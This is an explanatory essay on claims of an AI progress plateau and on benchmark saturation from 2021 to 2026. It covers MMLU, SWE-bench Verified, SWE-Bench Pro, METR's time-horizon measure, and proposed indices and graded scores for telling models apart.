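In March 2024, Marcus went through the essay claim by claim in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He wrote that there had been "obvious and immense progress", and named GPT-4 among the examples. But he said that the essay had been about obstacles to general intelligence, and that the problems he had described, including made-up facts and foolish mistakes, remained. He would have changed little apart from updating the examples and slightly softening the title, to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all of them. He also told Communications of the ACM that the essay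 was about why scaling would not lead to general intelligence.

This defence fits most of the original text, which concentrates on reliability and understanding. It fits the title less well, since most readers would take "hitting a wall" to mean progress was about to stop. The remark about diminishing returns was also a stronger claim than the defence suggests. The record on MMLU rose by more than ten points in the year after the essay, mainly because of larger models with more training.

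### The AI Index on flat scores

The AI Index, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, made the most careful remarks about flattening. In 2021 it wrote that performance was "starting to flatten" on some of the largest computer-vision benchmarks. It took this as a sign that researchers needed to agree on harder benchmarks, and listed several that already existed, including ImageNet-A. But in language, it found that progress was outpacing the tests.

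The 2023 edition of AI Index, which covered 2022, called the yearly gains on many benchmarks "marginal". The best top-1 accuracy on ImageNet had risen by 0.1 points. On a test of locating people's joints in photographs, the record was 94.3%, only 0.2 points higher than in 2020. In the same paragraph, AI Index noted that benchmarks were becoming saturated more quickly and that researchers were releasing broader ones. Besides BIG-bench, it named HELM, a Stanford project that scores language models on fairness, offensive output and efficiency as well as accuracy.

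Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reported that the AI Index team had examined more than 50 benchmarks and found so little progress on most of them that it left some out of its report. Vanessa Parli, a member of the Index's steering committee, said that "there just isn't really any improvement to be made" on these tests, and called for newer and more comprehensive ones. She did not think that AI was nearly perfect, and said that ChatGPT did well on some benchmarks but gave wrong answers when people used it.

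Parli was probably right about ImageNet, where bad labels accounted for much of the remaining error. For many other tests, her conclusion was an assumption. She put most of them at 80 to 90% accuracy, and scores in that range can also level off because the remaining problems are hard. On a test of open-ended questions about pictures, the best system scored 84.3%, above one human baseline of about 80%, but a better system might still have reached 95%.

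### Three tests from January 2021 to March 2023

The interview with Parli appeared on 3 April 2023, less than three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The table compares the best scores on two older tests and one broader test over the preceding 26 months.

| | Start of 2021 | End of 2022 | After GPT-4, March 2023 | Total gain in points | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 90.3 (DeBERTa, Microsoft) | 91.3 (Vega v2, JD) | 91.3 (Vega v2, JD) | 1.0 | 10% |
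| ImageNet, top-1 | 90.2% (Google) | 91.0% (CoCa, Google) | 91.1% (BASIC-L, Google) | 0.9 | 9% |
| MMLU | 48.9% (UnifiedQA) | 75.2% (Flan-PaLM, Google) | 86.4% (GPT-4, OpenAI) | 37.5 | 73% |

Someone who followed only SuperGLUE and ImageNet would have seen about one point of progress on each in more than two years. Over the same period the error on MMLU fell by nearly three-quarters. The difference is not just that MMLU had more room in percentage points, because the share of error removed is also much larger. (As with the ImageNet contest, wrong official answers make these shares minimum estimates.)

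Guessing makes the rise on MMLU look smaller than it was. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest among four options, its score is

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

By this formula, UnifiedQA knew the answers to 32% of the questions, Flan-PaLM to 67% and GPT-4 to 82%. (Real models also have partial knowledge and can rule out some of the options, so these are only rough figures.)

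The three rows are not strictly comparable, because researchers tested the models differently. The record systems on SuperGLUE and ImageNet were trained on those benchmarks' own training examples, but the MMLU models had no such training. The test method also varied among the MMLU models. UnifiedQA answered directly. Flan-PaLM, which was trained to follow instructions on many other tasks, reached 75.2% by writing out its reasoning several times and choosing the most common answer. GPT-4 was given five solved questions before each new one.

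Such differences can change a score by several points. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the largest GPT-3 scored 37.7% on MMLU with no solved examples and 43.9% with a few. That gain of about six points came from the method of testing alone, but it is much smaller than a rise of 37.5 points.

A more serious doubt is that later models may have seen some of MMLU's questions and answers in training, since the questions came from public websites and developers train language models on text from the web. This could have raised their scores without making them better at new exam questions, and the totals in the table do not show by how much.

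The record systems on the older tests also did not include the best language models of the time. OpenAI published no SuperGLUE or ImageNet score for GPT-4, so the unchanged records in March 2023 are no measure of how well it would have done. By then the leading companies were reporting results on MMLU and similar tests. The SuperGLUE record stayed flat both because fewer teams were trying to break it and because scores had little room left to rise.

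MMLU also tests different skills from SuperGLUE. Most of its questions require knowledge of a subject, while SuperGLUE's tasks depend on understanding what words and sentences mean. The rise in MMLU scores is good evidence that language models were improving quickly between 2021 and 2023, but it does not show that they had improved as much at the skills in SuperGLUE. It gives no evidence about vision, because the questions contain only text.

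Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that MMLU would be "an enduring and informative goalpost". Two and a half years later, GPT-4 raised the best score on the test to within 3.4 points of the estimate for experts.

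## Flattening scores and plateau claims from 2024 to 2026

MMLU separated the leading models for about eighteen months after GPT-4. By late 2024 the best scores were close to the limit set by the test's faulty questions, and commentators were again saying that AI progress had slowed. Some had better evidence than a saturated test, including accounts from inside the leading companies.

### The last few points on MMLU

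In December 2023 Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU, just above the 89.8% that the test's makers had estimated for experts. Much of the gain came from the testing method. Gemini Ultra wrote 32 solutions to each question and gave the most common answer if enough of them agreed. GPT-4 scored 87.3% when Google tested it the same way. When the models were shown five solved examples and gave a single answer, GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7%. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1 raised the best score to 92.3%.

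Gema and colleagues (2024) checked thousands of MMLU questions by hand for *Are We Done with MMLU?* and estimated that 6.5% contained an error, such as a wrong official answer or two correct options. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked.

If no model could match the official answer to a faulty question, the ceiling would be 93.5% and o1 would be 1.2 points below it. From GPT-4 to o1, the gap to a perfect score shrank by 43%, but the gap to that ceiling shrank by 83%. The true reduction in errors is probably between the two, because a model choosing among four options will match some wrong official answers by luck.

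### Three claims of a slowdown

On 13 April 2024 Gary Marcus published a piece on large language models (LLMs) titled *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. His evidence included scores on MMLU, where OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was hardly better than the GPT-4 of a year earlier. He also pointed out that several companies had caught up with GPT-4 and none had gone far beyond it.

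MMLU was a poor test of Marcus's claim, because GPT-4 had left little room for improvement. On GPQA, a harder set of science questions, the best score had risen from about 39% to 50% in the four months before his post. But other evidence supports him. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Its revised estimate is about four minutes for the original GPT-4, the November 2023 version, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus of March 2024. For software tasks, the pause Marcus described seems to have been real, though it was nearly over.

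The press reports of November 2024 did not depend on public benchmarks. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3, and that some employees found it no more reliable at programming than earlier models. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

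These accounts came from people who had seen unreleased models, so outsiders could not check them at the time. They mainly concerned pretraining, so they were narrower than many of the headlines. The Information and Reuters reported that the companies were turning to other ways of improving their models. OpenAI had already released an early version of o1, the first well-known result of those methods.

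OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set high expectations. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and in the New Yorker Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. Much of the disappointment came from those expectations and from the simple mistakes that users soon found.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the discussion site LessWrong, lists METR's time-horizon estimates of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, and 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 came out less than four months after o3, and an increase of about half in that period implies a doubling every six or seven months, close to the average pace since 2019. People who compared GPT-5 with the original GPT-4 would have seen a far larger change, but companies were now releasing models so often that each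 one was only slightly better than the last.

Some of the forum's readers compared GPT-5 with a much faster forecast, the scenario *AI 2027*. One noted that the scenario required a score of 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by the end of August, when the best score was about 75%. Another doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's time horizon by the end of the year, and none did. But progress can be steady and still fall behind an ambitious forecast, and faulty tests in the benchmark made 85% almost unreachable.

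### The same months on harder tests

Four harder tests cover the period of these claims:

- GPQA has multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people with or studying for doctorates. The scores below are for its 198-question "Diamond" set.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects.
- FrontierMath has several hundred mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, that can take specialists hours or days.
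- Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions in many subjects.

| Model | Released | GPQA | SWE-bench Verified | FrontierMath | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, OpenAI | May 2024 | 54% | 33% | under 2% | 3% |
| o1, OpenAI | December 2024 | 78% | 49% | under 2% | 8% |
| GPT-5, OpenAI | August 2025 | 86% | 75% | 26% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI | December 2025 | 92% | 80% | 40% | 35% |
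| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google | February 2026 | 94% | 81% | | 44% |

(The companies and test makers used different settings, and researchers tested some of the models after their release.)

From GPT-4o to o1, MMLU scores rose by less than four points, while GPQA scores rose by about 24. By early 2026, GPQA scores were close to their limit, and SWE-bench Verified scores had almost stopped rising. Scores on two other tests were still rising quickly, but someone following only GPQA and SWE-bench Verified could have announced another plateau.

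Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that leading models had failed, so GPT-4o's low score of 3% partly reflected that selection, as BERT's low score on SuperGLUE had. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted 29% of the exam's official answers in chemistry and biology. OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to many of its problems, announced a score of 25% on that test for an early version of o3 in December 2024. But Epoch AI, which built the test, measured about 10% for the version released in April 2025.

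### What reasoning training changed

OpenAI's o1 differed from GPT-4o mainly in its later training, which used reinforcement learning. For a mathematics problem, for example, the model writes out a long solution, software checks the final answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The model learns to try several approaches and correct its own mistakes. It can also use more computation on a hard question by working on it for longer.

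Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, became a useful test of the claims about pretraining. OpenAI described it as its largest model so far. It had far more pretraining than GPT-4o but lacked the kind of reasoning training used for o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI compared it with.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
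| SWE-bench Verified | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| MMLU in several languages | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, so extra pretraining still helped. But the small model with reasoning training did far better in mathematics and programming. It did slightly worse than GPT-4o on the multilingual version of MMLU, which depends more on knowledge.

The reports of November 2024 were therefore broadly right that pretraining alone had become a less attractive way to improve models. But they were poor evidence that AI as a whole would slow down, since another way of using computation was beginning to produce gains. Pretraining also remains important, because reasoning training starts from a pretrained model.

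Epoch AI compared several measures of AI capability over time and found a clear acceleration around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. It warned that the measures relied heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

### Two programming tests and their faulty tasks

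OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the best score on the test had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. This looked like a slowdown, and OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test.

In each task, a model receives a description of a software fault and the code as it was before the fix. The model edits the code without seeing the tests used to grade the result. It passes if every test for the repair succeeds and nothing else breaks.

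OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description did not specify. In one, a correct fix failed unless it included a new function named `get_annotation`, which the description did not mention. Other tests checked for fixes to additional bugs that the description had left out.

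That proportion amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every other task but none of these would score 83.6%. *AI 2027* had forecast a score of 85% by August 2025, which would have required passing some of the faulty tasks.

GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning suggested that memory helped. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not mention, and GPT-5.2 remembered it from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got its own models and models from Anthropic and Google to reproduce parts of some tasks or their official solutions from memory. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the record had gained in six months. Earlier models may have solved some of them too, so this does not explain the gain, but it shows that a six-point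 rise could be weak evidence of progress.

The official leaderboard had also stopped separating the best systems. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the top ten scores spanned 19.2 points in September 2024. Two years later, the top ten all scored between 76% and 80%, and no two differed by a statistically significant amount. Together, however, those ten systems had solved 91% of the tasks, so scores near 80% did not mark a fixed limit. The benchmark also rejected some correct repairs and accepted some faulty ones. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the typical system's apparently successful repairs.

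In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, which had longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

OpenAI had used AI models to help find the faults. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code for each, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken (27.4%). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). The faults included tests that were too strict, missing or misleading instructions, and tests so lenient that they accepted incomplete work.

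The best model scored 80.3%, which means it passed about 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the lower count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56. Lenient tests probably account for some of these passes, but there are too few such tests to account for all of them.

Broken tasks cannot explain the whole rise of 57 points. Even if the early model failed every broken task and the later one passed them all, they would account for no more than 34 points, so at least 23 must have come from sound tasks. OpenAI had also found memorised solutions much less often on this test than on SWE-bench Verified. The exact size of the true improvement is uncertain, but it was clearly large, and it came while scores on SWE-bench Verified had nearly stopped rising.

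### A measure without a top score

METR's time horizon avoids a percentage scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people typically need to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It does not measure how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. The organisation hires professionals in software, machine learning and computer security, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks. Each model then makes six attempts at every task. METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success, which falls as the human time t increases:

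chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction in the denominator is 1 and the chance of success is 50%. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which makes b about 0.8. According to the curve, GPT-5 would complete nearly nine in ten 10-minute tasks and about one in four 8-hour tasks.

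| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

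(METR enlarged its set of tasks in early 2026, so the estimates do not all come from the same version.)

The horizon grew about 21,600-fold in the seven years from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling roughly every six months. Marcus wrote his April 2024 post during the one obvious pause in the table.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the pause in the time horizon around 4 minutes more convincing, because even a modest improvement should have moved the horizon a long way. It also means that part of the rapid rise after Claude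 3 Opus required less improvement than it appears to, and the later rise required more.

### Running out of long tasks

The time horizon has no top score, but the tasks used to measure it have a maximum length. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Once a model completes nearly all of them, the estimated task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% depends on a few very long tasks, or on extending the curve beyond them.

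In March 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twelve times the lower, a difference of over a year of progress if horizons double every four months. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had estimated human completion times rather than measured ones.

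METR (2026) calculated in March that correcting errors in these times might reduce the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

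The rate of progress is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the estimates to allow for uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. An error that scales every horizon by the same factor does not change how fast they grow. The analysis could not test one possible bias, that METR had given harder tasks to more capable people.

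In November METR published results on new, longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on programming and optimisation. In January Cotra had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by March she thought this was far too low. The November result was close to her original forecast, though it came from a different set of tasks.

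The update also included work that software cannot easily mark, where models were improving but still weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results do not support a plateau, but they show why the 27-hour figure should not be applied to all kinds of work.

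Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objected that METR's trend exaggerates what AI can do in practice. He used a general index of AI capability to extend the trend to September 2026, and got a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That was 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's data on its own internal work, and 177 times Google's horizon of about 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

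Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation he chose to criticise. METR's own measurement in November was up to 27 hours at 50% success, and the horizon at 80% is always shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was about one hour at 80% and twelve hours at 50%. But the rest of his criticism fits METR's warnings. Its tasks have clear instructions and need no knowledge of a particular company, while real work is messier. The internal data are better evidence of how useful AI was in those companies, but they cover only a few months, so METR's data are better evidence of how AI's skills had changed since 2019.

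### What makes a benchmark saturate

To find out why some tests last longer than others, Akhtar and colleagues turned saturation into a number. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in their scores:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

An index near 1 means the top five are too close to separate, and an index near 0 means they are clearly apart. The researchers counted 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. They rated 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated.

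These totals depend on how the uncertainty is calculated. It normally shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues made it shrink more slowly so that a few enormous tests would not dominate the results. They treated a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. Suppose the top model on that test scores 92% and the fifth scores 90%. Their method gives R = 0.49 and an index of 0.78, which counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions counted, R would be 4.9 and the index practically zero. When the researchers counted all the questions in every benchmark, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% remained in the same category.

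The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the maximum. A test on which five models all score around 40% would get a high value, though Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and reserve "saturation" for scores near the limit. Their conference slides give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example of a test on which models had similar scores until a new approach separated them. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) applied the index to different types of task. Mathematics tests with a high index all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing tests also had a high index, but their top scores were well below the maximum. Majumdar attributes this to the ambiguity of the writing tasks, since people disagree about what good writing is.

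Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Akhtar and colleagues considered all the properties together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of questions follows partly from the formula, because more questions reduce the standard error and so lower the index.

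Hiding the test questions had no detectable benefit, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to show that hiding them doesn't help. Benchmarks assembled by experts seemed to last longer than those written by paid crowd workers, but the researchers acknowledged that age might explain some of the difference, since the crowd-written ones were older on average.

Dong and colleagues studied how pass-or-fail scoring can also flatten results by discarding differences between models. They used ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which an answer can always be improved. With the contest scores, the ten best models fell into three statistically distinct groups. When the researchers rescored the same answers only by whether they beat the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the three groups became one.

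Raising the pass mark helped only partly. When a model had to beat the contest winner, the newest ten separated into two groups, but 89% of the models released before 2026 scored zero on everything. Dong and colleagues proposed a graded score instead. For a quantity J, such as how much faster a program runs, it is

score = log(J / J₀) / log(J₁ / J₀)

where J₀ is a baseline and J₁ is a human or expert result. Scores cannot go below 0 or above 3. Suppose that a program starts at normal speed and an expert makes it 4 times faster. An AI that makes it twice as fast scores 0.5, and one that makes it 16 times faster scores 2. With a pass mark set at the expert's result, the first AI would fail, while the second would get no more credit than the expert.

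The researchers tried this on 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test in which AI agents work through a computer's command line. Three models tied when graded only on pass or fail. On one task, all three passed every time, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times faster, while the other two typically made it 1.3 times faster. With only three attempts per task, the experiment was too small to rank the models reliably overall.

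A graded score also needs a quantity to measure. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks had a suitable one, and none of the 30 tasks that the researchers sampled from SWE-bench Verified did, because a program repair usually either works or does not. Judges can still compare the written solutions, as they did for easy questions in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*. But this method's advantage shrank when the experimenters kept only questions that more models had solved, because strong and weak answers to those questions had fewer visible differences.
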